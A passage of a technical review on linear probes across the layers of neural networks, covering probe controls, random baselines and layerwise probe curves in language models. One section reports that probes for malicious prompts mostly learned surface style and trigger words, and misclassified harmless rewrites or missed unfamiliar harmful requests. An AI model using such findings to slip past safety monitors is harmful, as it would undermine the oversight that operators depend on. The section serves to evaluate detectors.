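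Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" settles the sport by itself. As Google DeepMind's second post shows, attention in the first two layers collects the tokens of the name at the position of the last one. For a two-token name the result is roughly a sum, one vector for the first name plus one for the surname. Any linear score $s$ with a constant term then satisfies

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan}),$$

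because the same four vectors appear on both sides. Suppose a probe scores both real basketball players above its threshold. Then at least one of the swapped names is above the threshold too, whoever that person is and whatever they play. It is the example with $a$ and $b$ again, with names in place of numbers.

As in that example, a linear probe can still pick out one combination, here a single athlete, but it cannot in general accept a long list of real names and reject the swapped ones. This is not an obstacle if the dataset contains no swapped names.

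MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then look up the sport. To track this, the DeepMind team built a probe from the model's own weights by combining the output map of one attention head in layer 16 with the unembedding for the three sports. At layer 16, reading from the last token of the name, the probe was right for 98% of athletes. The head therefore does pick up the sport through a linear map, as expected from the argument from many readers. When the team applied the same probe to earlier layers, its accuracy reached about 90% by layer 6 and had mostly levelled off by layer 8.

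Some later MLPs still had a sizeable effect on the answer. The team guesses that they strengthen a signal already present, which would lower the loss without changing accuracy. If so, this is gradual refinement that a plot of probe accuracy would not show.

#### Nonlinearly encoded, or not yet computed?

After layer 1, the vector encodes the athlete's identity, but a linear probe predicts the sport poorly. Whether the sport counts as nonlinearly encoded at that point depends on which nonlinear probes one allows.

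Some nonlinear function can recover the sport from this vector, since the next five MLPs do it. But the link between George Brett and baseball is in the weights of those MLPs, and the vector contains only his name. If a researcher trains a small nonlinear probe on 1,200 of the athletes and tests it on the remaining 300, it should do about as badly as a linear one, because the first group's sports don't help predict the second's, apart from hints such as the origin of a surname. The nonlinear probe could score well on its training names only by memorising them. By the standard of a modest probe, the model hasn't computed the sport yet, and the probe gap should be small.

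Some properties follow a rule, such as whether a person's first name and surname begin with the same letter. If both initials are linearly accessible, a small nonlinear probe can learn the rule from some names and apply it to others. The property would then be nonlinearly encoded in the strict sense, and the probe gap would be wide. The early-nonlinearity claim therefore requires both that a property depend on two tokens and that the tokens combine by a rule a probe can learn from examples. Facts about named people mostly don't follow such a rule.

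The DeepMind team also considered a stronger form of nonlinearity in the early layers. The first MLPs would scramble each name into a code unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a token, and later MLPs would look up the code. Linear probes for the sport should then be at chance during the scrambling and improve suddenly afterwards. In the third post, the team trained new probes at each layer on 80% of the names and tested them on the rest. Accuracy improved fairly smoothly, with one larger step between layers 4 and 5. This rules out pure scrambling, though the team thinks a partial version may be true.

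In the third post, the researchers also measured how far the vectors for real and swapped names depart from the equation above. On a scale where 100% is a complete break from the equation, the departure grew from about 30% after layer 2 to about 50% after layer 6. Over the same layers, the sport became easier to read. The representation was becoming less linear in the tokens of the name but more linear in the sport, so it is incomplete to say that a network "becomes more linear" without naming the property.

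### One level of grammar per layer

Unlike facts about athletes, which are arbitrary, grammar has a short list of rules that build large units from small ones. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) give a formal result about intermediate layers for context-free grammars, which expand a sentence into phrases, those into smaller phrases, and so on down to words. The researchers require every sentence to have exactly $d$ levels of expansion, and all rules for a given type of phrase to have the same length.

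For any such grammar, they construct a transformer with $d$ blocks, followed by $5d+7$ feedforward layers, that assigns almost no probability to ungrammatical next words. The blocks work upwards from the words. In block $i$, attention gathers the level-$i$ symbols that make up one phrase. The MLP, which stores the grammar's rules as a lookup table, identifies the phrase's type and writes it into a coordinate reserved for level $i+1$. Residual connections preserve the levels below, and the coordinates for levels above $i+1$ are still zero.

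For sentences whose trees have the same shape, the case Nandakumar and colleagues consider, a linear probe for a phrase type at level 4 would thus fail up to block 2 and succeed from block 3 on. In most of the earlier blocks, the probe would fail because the network has not yet computed the phrase type, not because the type is encoded nonlinearly. There is a nonlinear stage, but it lasts only half a block, so probing only between blocks would miss it. In this stage, each attention head outputs a single number that identifies the sequence of symbols it has gathered, and the MLP immediately after it converts this number into a phrase type.

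This is evidence about what a transformer can do, since Nandakumar and colleagues set the weights by hand. Attention in their model depends only on position, and each grammatical state has its own place, whereas trained networks pack many features into shared dimensions. They do not explain how ordinary training would produce anything similar. They also do not prove that fewer blocks would be insufficient, so a trained network might well process several levels at once.

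### What the last layers can drop

The arguments so far allow linear accessibility to rise or stay level. The argument for a fall is that a vector has fewer uses after the last layer. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", later positions can read the vector at "Jordan" through attention, and the unembedding turns its final version into a prediction of the word after "Jordan". The last layer's output feeds no further attention, so it is used only for that prediction. Jordan's sport makes little difference to whether the next word is "plays", so keeping it in the vector no longer reduces the loss.

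Most properties that researchers probe for are like this at most positions. The current word's part of speech helps predict the next word, but perhaps only until the model has determined what kind of word should follow. The feature of training that guarantees a linear encoding of the next-token choice at the last layer does not guarantee one for any other property there.

However, a property can persist even if the model has no reason to keep it, because the residual stream retains what a layer has written until other layers cancel or overwrite it. Even if later additions make the old signal small by comparison, a probe can compensate with larger weights. The property becomes hard to read only if later layers write something else along the same directions. That seems likely in a model like Pythia 2.8B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions to hold a detailed prediction of the next token,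 but nobody has derived it from the training objective. Lee and colleagues list as an open problem why studies find clearer linear structure in the middle layers than in the final ones.

### The curves that follow

Each argument implies a different shape for a plot of linear-probe score against depth.

| Argument | Properties covered | Expected linear-probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear output layer | Whatever decides the next token | High at the last layer, unspecified before |
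| Small corrections | Whatever decides the next token | Smooth rise through the later layers |
| Many later readers | Properties that several components use | High by the first use, then level |
| Combination of tokens | Facts about names, types of phrase | Low, then a rise over the few layers that compute it |
| Late dropping | Properties the next token no longer depends on | Fall after the last use |

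Only combinations that follow a learnable rule should also produce a wide probe gap in the early layers, and the gap should close once a layer computes the combination.

A single property can follow two of these curves in the same prompt. At the last token of the athlete's name, the sport should become readable over layers 2 to 6, stay readable while later heads copy it, and perhaps fade after that. At the final word, "of", where the model has to name the sport, a probe should find little until the head in layer 16 copies the information there, and the score should then stay high through the last layer. Probing only the name would therefore show an early rise and possibly a decline, while probing only the final word would show a late rise that persists. Averaging over the two positions would give a curve that matches neither.

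## How much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself

The arguments about depth predict how probe scores change across layers, but a score depends on more than the representation. A probe can memorise its training examples or use a cue in the text that happens to correlate with the label. It can also score higher because its inputs are more numerous or larger. An influence that is equally strong at every layer shifts the whole curve of scores without changing its shape, but one that varies with depth can produce a rise unrelated to linear encoding or hide a real one.

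### Belinkov's survey

Researchers often cite Belinkov's survey in support of the depth claim, but it is a review of the probing method and reports no experiments of its own. Its framework involves two models and two datasets. The original model $f$, trained on a dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$, has a representation $f_l(x)$ of the input $x$ at layer $l$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a property and has its own labelled dataset, $\mathcal{D}_P$. The outcome is a single number,

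$$\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P),$$

which depends on all four items in the brackets.

Nobody can tell whether a probe score of 87.8 is high without a comparison. Researchers have compared probe scores with those from always guessing the most common class, probing static word vectors, probing a copy of the model with random weights and, at the upper end, human performance. The score also depends on the choice of probe. A few studies found that complex probes score higher than simple ones but rank representations in the same order. Belinkov calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal and notes that the order can flip under other measures.

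Belinkov also warns that a dataset is an imperfect stand-in for a task, and that few researchers had examined how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect the result. Researchers must choose the property in advance, usually from existing annotations, so a probe cannot reveal a property that nobody thought of.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, and found that probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations. Earlier researchers who altered representations to test whether models use a property reached conflicting conclusions.

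Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but that with good controls, probing can support relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted. The claim that linear encoding increases with depth is relative, so probing can support it, but Belinkov's survey does not make it. The closest passage is a remark that lower layers of language models focus on local phenomena and higher layers on global ones, which describes where properties appear but not whether any of them becomes more linear. The survey's discussion of linear and nonlinear probes covers complexity and memorisation, and does not mention depth.

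### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures memorisation by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 real part-of-speech tags. If *run* is assigned "adjective", it keeps that tag in every sentence. The language model cannot have learned these arbitrary labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

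Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, with two layers above its word embeddings.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random ones. Its advantage on real tags is therefore no evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech nonlinearly.

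Nonlinear probes tend to be less selective partly because they are larger. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, so a linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights, while the large MLP has over a million. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not consistently make probes more selective, but reducing the hidden layer to 10 units did.

An MLP can also combine features in ways that the language model may not. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often tagged *Systems* as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP found separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" and combined them itself.

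Memorisation changes with depth. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe scored 96.6% on real tags, slightly worse than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4, because accuracy on random tags had fallen from 71.2% to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech and is easier to recover close to the embeddings. This clue raises early scores more than late ones, so it can hide a rise in linear encoding but is unlikely to produce a false one.

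It is safer to report accuracy on the property and on the control task separately than to plot only the difference between them, selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that performance on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its own probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although another test had suggested the opposite. Each word always gets the same random tag, so accuracy on the control task also depends on how clearly the representation preserves the word's identity. If a later layer preserves that identity less clearly, selectivity rises even if the encoding of part of speech has not improved.

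The MLP's extra capacity to memorise matters for the early-nonlinearity claim if it varies with depth. On random tags, the MLP outscored the linear probe by 21.6 points in ELMo's first layer and 23.0 in the second. If that pattern holds more widely, memorisation would widen the gap between the probes by about the same amount at every layer and would not produce a gap that closes with depth. But two layers of a recurrent network are weak evidence about a transformer with dozens of layers.

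Surveys such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommend control tasks, though Belinkov notes that they are hard to adapt to properties of whole sentences. Researchers often shuffle the labels instead. *Inside the Loop* (2026) does this at every depth of a small transformer, and also probes an untrained model. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a flexible attention-based probe predicted a model's final answer with 88% accuracy, compared with 28% for the same kind of probe trained on random labels.

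Assigning a random label to each example is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's. Memorising those labels does not help on new examples, so even a probe that can memorise a great deal will score near chance. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the same words recur in the test set with the same labels, so memorisation raises the score.

Some probes have little capacity, so there is little to control for. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses the difference between two class averages as the probe direction, computes it on one dataset and applies it unchanged to another. It compares the results with those from random labels and from random directions.

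### The strongest probe or the shortest description

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes altogether. Let $T$ be the property, $R$ the representation and $H_q(T\mid R)$ the cross-entropy of a probe $q$. This cross-entropy equals the true uncertainty $H(T\mid R)$ plus a penalty, never negative, for the probe's departure from the true probabilities. Therefore

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

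A better probe gives a closer estimate of the information in the representation. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. They see no difference between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned to predict it.

They replace the control task with a *control function* $c$, such as one that swaps each contextual vector for the word's static embedding, and report the gain $I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$. BERT's vectors contained more information about grammatical relations between words than the static embeddings did in every language tested, but at most 12% more. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that control tasks and control functions are equivalent as long as they are randomised. The remaining dispute is over how complex a probe may be.

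Voita and Titov count complexity as part of the result, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the *online code*, she sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. With $K$ possible labels and blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total length in bits is

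$$L = |B_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{(r,y)\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y\mid r)},$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_{j-1}(y\mid r)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$ gives to the correct label $y$ of a representation $r$. The code is short only if the probe learns to predict well from few examples.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers.

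| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Code length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed for the probe's weights and prunes unneeded units, gave similar code lengths. After pruning, each hidden layer had 33 to 75 units for real tags and 137 to 481 for random ones.

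Code length also gave a more stable ranking of the layers than accuracy did. The first layer consistently had a shorter code than the second, but which of the two had higher accuracy depended on the random seed. The code for random tags grew steadily longer with depth, which supports Hewitt and Liang's view that word identity gets harder to recover. Real tags had the shortest code in the first layer, so in ELMo part of speech is easiest to extract before the last layer.

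The two proposals measure different things. The strongest probe estimates how much information a representation contains, while both claims about depth concern the form of that information. Following Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the strongest probe would therefore hide the difference between early and late layers that the claims describe.

Code length comes closer to measuring linearity, since a probe needs more examples to learn an awkward encoding. But a short code from a probe with two hidden layers does not show that the encoding is linear, because such a probe might need only a few examples to learn a regular nonlinear pattern, such as "$a$ differs from $b$".

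*Pareto Probing* (2020), also led by Pimentel, offers a compromise by trying many probes and keeping those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. If the early-nonlinearity claim is right, accuracy should rise steeply with probe complexity in early layers, while the simplest probes should already do well in late layers.

### When random features are enough

A linear probe can predict a property from a network that never learned it, even if the probe memorises nothing. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from a known result about random features. If a layer computes enough random nonlinear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth function of that input.

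They used a simulation to test how many features this takes. For each input, a fixed random map turned two hidden numbers between −1 and 1 into 256 cosines. A small ReLU network received only the cosines, and they fitted a linear probe to predict the two numbers from its output. With random weights, the probe's $R^2$ (the share of variance it explains) was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. Beyond very small widths, the probe's score did not distinguish a random network from a trained one.

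Predicting in the opposite direction did separate them. *Reverse predictivity* is the share of the representation's variance that a linear function of the hidden numbers $z$ explains:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\min_{W,\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}.$$

At a width of 1,024, it was 0.99 for a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 0.78 for one trained without it and about 0.2 for a random one. The ordinary $R^2$ was 1.000 for both trained networks. According to Kutluozen and colleagues, the readout needs large weights if the hidden numbers lie along directions in which the representation barely varies, so weight decay pushes the hidden numbers into the directions in which the representation varies most.

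They then tested DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, on drawings of people and animals. A linear probe recovered the positions of the figures with an $R^2$ of 0.88, but reverse predictivity was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for random weights. A low value is expected in a general-purpose model, whose representation has to hold much more than the positions of a few figures. It is also consistent with linear accessibility, which requires only that some weighted sum recover the property. Reverse predictivity tests the stronger claim that the property dominates the representation. Kutluozen and colleagues did not measure how reverse predictivity changes from layer to layer in any language model.

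A probe's score can rise with depth in a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 because later blocks have more channels, which give the probe more features to use. This cannot happen in a transformer, because its residual stream has the same width at every layer. Extra layers can still affect the score, since each one adds new nonlinear functions of the input even if its weights are random.

Experiments with random weights give different results for how probe scores change with depth. In Alain and Bengio's untrained MNIST network, linear-probe scores rose with depth. Voita and Titov randomised ELMo's two layers above the embeddings and found that part of speech had the same code length in both, 294 kilobits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) randomised a language model's transformer blocks 100 times while keeping its trained embeddings. Spatial location became harder to read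 linearly after the random blocks, with $R^2$ down to about 0.38 at the last layer, and the trained model was clearly better by the final layers. When the random baseline falls like this, even a flat curve for the trained model means that training has contributed to the later layers' scores.

In other cases, training hardly changes the score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a small graph transformer for properties of 32,054 molecules. An untrained copy scored within 0.036 of the trained model on every property, and for drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. A researcher therefore needs an untrained copy's scores at every layer to attribute a depth trend to training, because a single baseline for the whole network would not show any trend in the copy itself.

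### Cues in the text

A probe trained to detect harmful requests can easily learn something other than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of several language models to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same datasets. But a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95%, without using a language model.

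Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious prompts as harmless ones with the same form. For instance, "How to make a bomb" became a question about bread. On one set of these prompts, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B still classified about four in five as malicious (20.6% accuracy). When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to 96.0%. The probe had learned the style of the requests, along with trigger words such as "kill" in "How to kill a Python process". An MLP probe also failed on the rewritten prompts.

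When asked directly, the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly, so the probe's failure does not show that they lack a representation of harm. Style and harm went together in the training data, so the probe could fit the labels using style instead of harm.

A 2026 method by Garg measures how much of a score such cues could explain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's score $R^2_H$ between a *floor* $\rho^2_O$, the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a *ceiling* $\rho^2_I$, the best possible from the whole input:

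$$U_H = \frac{R^2_H - \rho^2_O}{\rho^2_I - \rho^2_O}.$$

The denominator is the *headroom*, and $U_H$ is the share of it that the probe recovers. In one test, small transformers had to combine the results of simulated studies, and the ceiling and floor were known exactly. When Garg made the studies noisier, a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so $U_H$ went from 0.78 to 0.82, and the representation was as good as before.

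Garg also computed floors for published probes of language models. Fragments of place names alone predicted the coordinates of places worldwide with an $R^2$ of 0.61, but the published probes recovered most of the headroom above that floor. For places in New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36, so the probes showed little beyond the names. For statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier using only the text predicted truth with 97% to 99% accuracy. But probes trained on those statements also reached 97% on statements about Spanish–English translations, where the text classifier was at chance, so the probes had learned something more general than wording.

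A high floor leaves a probe's score little room to rise with depth. The cues behind the floor, such as particular words, are linearly accessible near the embeddings, so they raise the early scores most. Subtracting the floor does not correct for this. The floor depends only on the input, so it is the same for every layer, and subtracting it leaves the shape of the curve unchanged.

The malicious-prompt probes show this compression. From the first layer to the middle one, their accuracy on familiar datasets rose by only 2 to 6 points in the three models, because it started at 94% or more. On AdvBench, an unfamiliar set of harmful requests, it rose by 8 to 14 points. Wang and colleagues stress that the probes fail on unfamiliar data at all three depths they tested, and none detected even half of the AdvBench requests. Still, accuracy rose several times more on AdvBench, where the cues from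 training were less useful.

A fixed margin over a baseline is a simpler safeguard. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes for moral content to beat a classifier based on word frequencies by at least 10 points.

### Activation scale and sample size

Residual-stream vectors tend to get longer with depth, which can create a false rise in linear accessibility. Take the ridge probe, with its weight penalty $\lambda$, and suppose that a later layer holds exactly the same vectors as an earlier one, multiplied by $s$. Writing $V = sW$ gives

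$$\lVert Y - sXW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 = \lVert Y - XV\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{s^2}\lVert V\rVert^2.$$

If the later layer's vectors are the earlier layer's vectors multiplied by $s$, a probe on the later layer behaves like a probe on the earlier one with a penalty $s^2$ times smaller. Making the vectors ten times longer, for example, makes the penalty effectively a hundred times weaker. If the penalty was lowering the score, the score rises even though the encoding is the same.

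The choice of penalty can change a probe's score substantially. Kutluozen and colleagues first used one fixed penalty for all their probes of DINOv3, which put the random network at a disadvantage because its features varied less. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation instead doubled that network's $R^2$ from 0.33 to 0.66. The same bias can arise between two layers of one network. Choosing the penalty separately for each layer largely removes it, as does rescaling each layer's activations to a common variance, although a few outlier activations can still cause problems.

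Probes are usually trained on the same number of examples at every layer, but having too few lowers an MLP's score more than a linear probe's. The MLP may then miss a nonlinear encoding in an early layer, making the gap between the two probes' scores look too small there. The shortage matters less in later layers, where a linear probe already does well. Small datasets can therefore hide a gap that shrinks with depth, which is the pattern the early-nonlinearity claim predicts.

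Small gaps are also hard to distinguish from noise. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared a linear probe on BERT with a 20-unit MLP on the task of detecting whether two words in a sentence had been swapped. The probes' scores differed by 1.3 points, but 65,536 training and 16,384 test examples were not enough to establish that the difference was real. Using a deliberately cautious formula, they estimated that this would take 2.4 million training examples. They concluded that the two probes probably did not differ on this task.

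Estimating selectivity takes even more data, because selectivity is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error is twice as large for this difference as for a single score, so it takes four times as many examples to get the same bound.

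## Linear probes applied to every layer of language models

When researchers train a linear probe on each layer of a language model, some scores rise all the way to the last layer, and others rise and then level off. Many peak in the middle layers, and a few decline from an early layer on.

Probing every layer became common with BERT. Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, recount that Tenney and colleagues showed in 2019 that BERT resolves the standard tasks of language analysis in sequence across its layers. Several groups also found that sentence structure was easiest to decode in the middle layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, point out that the studies reporting a gradual progression from surface features to meaning mostly examined encoders such as BERT, in which attention runs in both directions.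 Later studies that found meaning most accessible in the middle layers mostly examined decoders, such as GPT models. Tikhomirova and Wulff think each pattern may be right for the type of model in which it was found.

### Scores that rise to the last layer

The theory of the output layer predicts a high probe score at the final layer for any property that decides the next token. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, measured such a property in LLaMA 2. For each of 50 well-known facts, they had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting the fact and 100 supporting a false alternative. They gave LLaMA 2 a passage followed by a question about the fact, and used a linear probe on the vectors of the question's tokens to predict which kind of passage came before. The question's wording stayed the same, so the probe could succeed only if attention had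 carried information from the passage to the question's tokens.

The passages also largely determined the model's answers. The 7-billion-parameter chat model answered correctly 80% of the time after a true passage and 5% of the time after a false one. At the last token of the question, the information a linear probe could use rose with depth, fastest in the early layers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it rose more slowly and dipped in the last few layers. Ju and colleagues suggest that a model this large does not need all of its final layers, but they did not test this.

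### Nine tasks in one model

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, found that probe accuracy changed with depth in several different ways within a single model. They trained logistic-regression probes on nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen families, using nine two-class datasets. The table gives the probes' accuracy (%) at six depths of LLaMA-2 7B. The last column gives their measure of difficulty, which is how often a different model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, answered correctly when asked directly.

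| Dataset | First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 73.0 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94 |
| STSA (sentences from film reviews) | 67.8 | 51.3 | 84.7 | 89.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 90 |
| Cities (which country a city is in) | 48.7 | 93.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 77 |
| HateEval (hateful tweets) | 72.5 | 80.6 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 83.1 | 76 |
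| StrategyQA (questions needing several steps) | 58.4 | 65.7 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 69.9 | 67.0 | 70 |
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 70.5 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 89.5 | 66 |
| CommonClaim (general claims) | 74.0 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 73.4 | 74.3 | 56 |
| Counterfact (true and false facts) | 49.3 | 68.4 | 79.7 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 73.9 | 53 |
| Coinflip (is the coin still heads up?) | 54.5 | 61.5 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 51 |

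Accuracy on film reviews and hateful tweets was highest at the last of the six layers. On Cities it was close to perfect by the middle layers and stayed there. On StrategyQA, Counterfact and Coinflip it peaked halfway and then fell by 6 to 10 points. In Gemma-7B, accuracy on the same three tasks fell by 11 to 31 points, with Coinflip dropping from 88% to 57%. Coinflip has only 500 questions, 100 of them for testing, so the 10-point fall in LLaMA-2 may be partly noise, but the 31-point fall in Gemma-7B is too large for noise to explain.

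Two rows show how accuracy can mislead. On STSA, the probe at a quarter of the depth had an accuracy of 51.3%, barely above chance, but an AUC of 0.91. (The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and chance is 0.5.) The probe therefore ranked the sentences well, and the dip in the accuracy curve came from a badly placed threshold rather than from the representation.

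On CommonClaim, accuracy was flat from the first layer on, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the models already understand this task in shallow layers. However, a probe that always gives the more common answer would be right about three quarters of the time. At the first layer, the probe's F1 score, which is low when a probe rarely finds the positive class, was 0.03. The AUC rose from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.74 halfway through, so the encoding did improve with depth even though accuracy stayed flat.

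### Scores that level off

Probe scores for place and time follow a pattern much like the one for Cities. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, Gurnee and Tegmark probed LLaMA-2 and Pythia for the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books, and the scores levelled off about halfway through the network.

For some properties, probe accuracy is level almost from the first layer because the text states the property outright. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) had models read about someone turning around in a room and name the object in view after the last turn. The text gave each turn, such as "Turn to the right by 270 degrees", and the object then in view. Linear probes at the end of each instruction recovered the turn's direction and angle with more than 99% accuracy in most layers. Li and Subramani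 probed 25 models for grammatical inflection in English and found it similarly easy to read at every layer.

### Scores that peak in the middle

Most of the curves for meaning, opinion and truth peak somewhere in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list several examples. When Tigges and colleagues probed GPT-2 small and two Pythia models for the sentiment of film reviews, scores peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the end. Kim and colleagues got their best results for political perspective in the middle layers of three 7-billion-parameter models. Agarwal and colleagues examined six properties, including sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness, and found that both probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

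#### Ratings of words

Tikhomirova and Wulff ran the broadest survey of this kind. They probed five encoders, and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters, for 58 psycholinguistic features. These measure properties of words, such as how concrete a word is, how pleasant people find it, how old they were when they learned it and how quickly they recognise it. For each feature and layer, Tikhomirova and Wulff used ridge regression to predict the human measurements from the vectors of 4,000 words.

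Tikhomirova and Wulff gave the model each word alone, put it in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", or averaged its vectors over 50 natural sentences. Context raised the median score by 0.11 and improved scores for every feature. Scores for words alone peaked more sharply and in later layers, while scores for words in context followed flatter curves, staying at 80% to 90% of their maximum over much of the network. The choice of input had about as large an effect as the choice of model.

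The last layer was never the best. In decoders, the last fifth of the layers contained only 0.86% of the best layers, compared with the 20% expected if depth made no difference. The last layer was only modestly worse than the best, by 0.07 on average.

The choice of measure substantially changes these numbers only for encoders. The main measure is the probe's $R^2$ on the real values minus its $R^2$ on shuffled values. On shuffled values $R^2$ was always negative, as low as −0.58, because a probe that fits noise predicts new words worse than a constant guess. Subtracting this negative number raises the score most for layers whose probes overfit noise badly. The last fifth of encoder layers contained 7.4% of the best layers under the main measure but 29.7% under plain $R^2$, which is more than an even share of 20%. For decoders, plain $R^2$ gave 0.52%, close to the result from the main measure.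 The late decline is therefore well supported for decoders but doubtful for encoders.

#### Correct and incorrect answers

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied truth using multiple-choice questions in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They gave five models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a question followed by a candidate answer and took the vector at the last token. They then computed the average difference between the vectors for right and wrong answers to 50 questions and used it as a linear probe. The probe selects the candidate whose vector lies furthest in that direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it picked the right answer 66.5% of the time in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 44.4% for choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability.

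Armstrong and colleagues report that the best depth was between 56% and 70% in all five models, and interpret this as a consistent transition from processing syntax to judging answers. The evidence for the peak's position is weak. They tested only depths from 60% to 90%, so an earlier layer might have done better. In Llama-3.2-1B, they used validation data to select layer 9 of 16, which had an accuracy of 44.7%, but layer 12 reached 53.2%. The results do support a decline in accuracy towards the final layers of the Gemma and Qwen models.

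They also found no single direction for correctness. In two of the models, the directions for ARC-Challenge, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, were nearly at right angles to each other, with cosine similarities below 0.15. A curve for "truth" may therefore apply only to the dataset it was measured on.

#### Which way the viewer faces

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the text gives the direction and angle of each turn, but the model has to work out which way the viewer ends up facing. This final direction is the total of all the turns, with 360 degrees counting as zero. If every turn is either 0 or 180 degrees, two turns combine as $a$ and $b$ do in the exclusive-or example, so no weighted sum of the turns gives the answer.

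In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on text and pictures, the accuracy of a linear probe for this orientation rose over layers 1 to 20 and fell over layers 21 to 28. It was well below the near-perfect scores for direction and angle. Probes were even less accurate on LLaMA-2 7B, which also did worse on the task itself, naming the right object 19% of the time, compared with 49% for Qwen.

#### Greek word order

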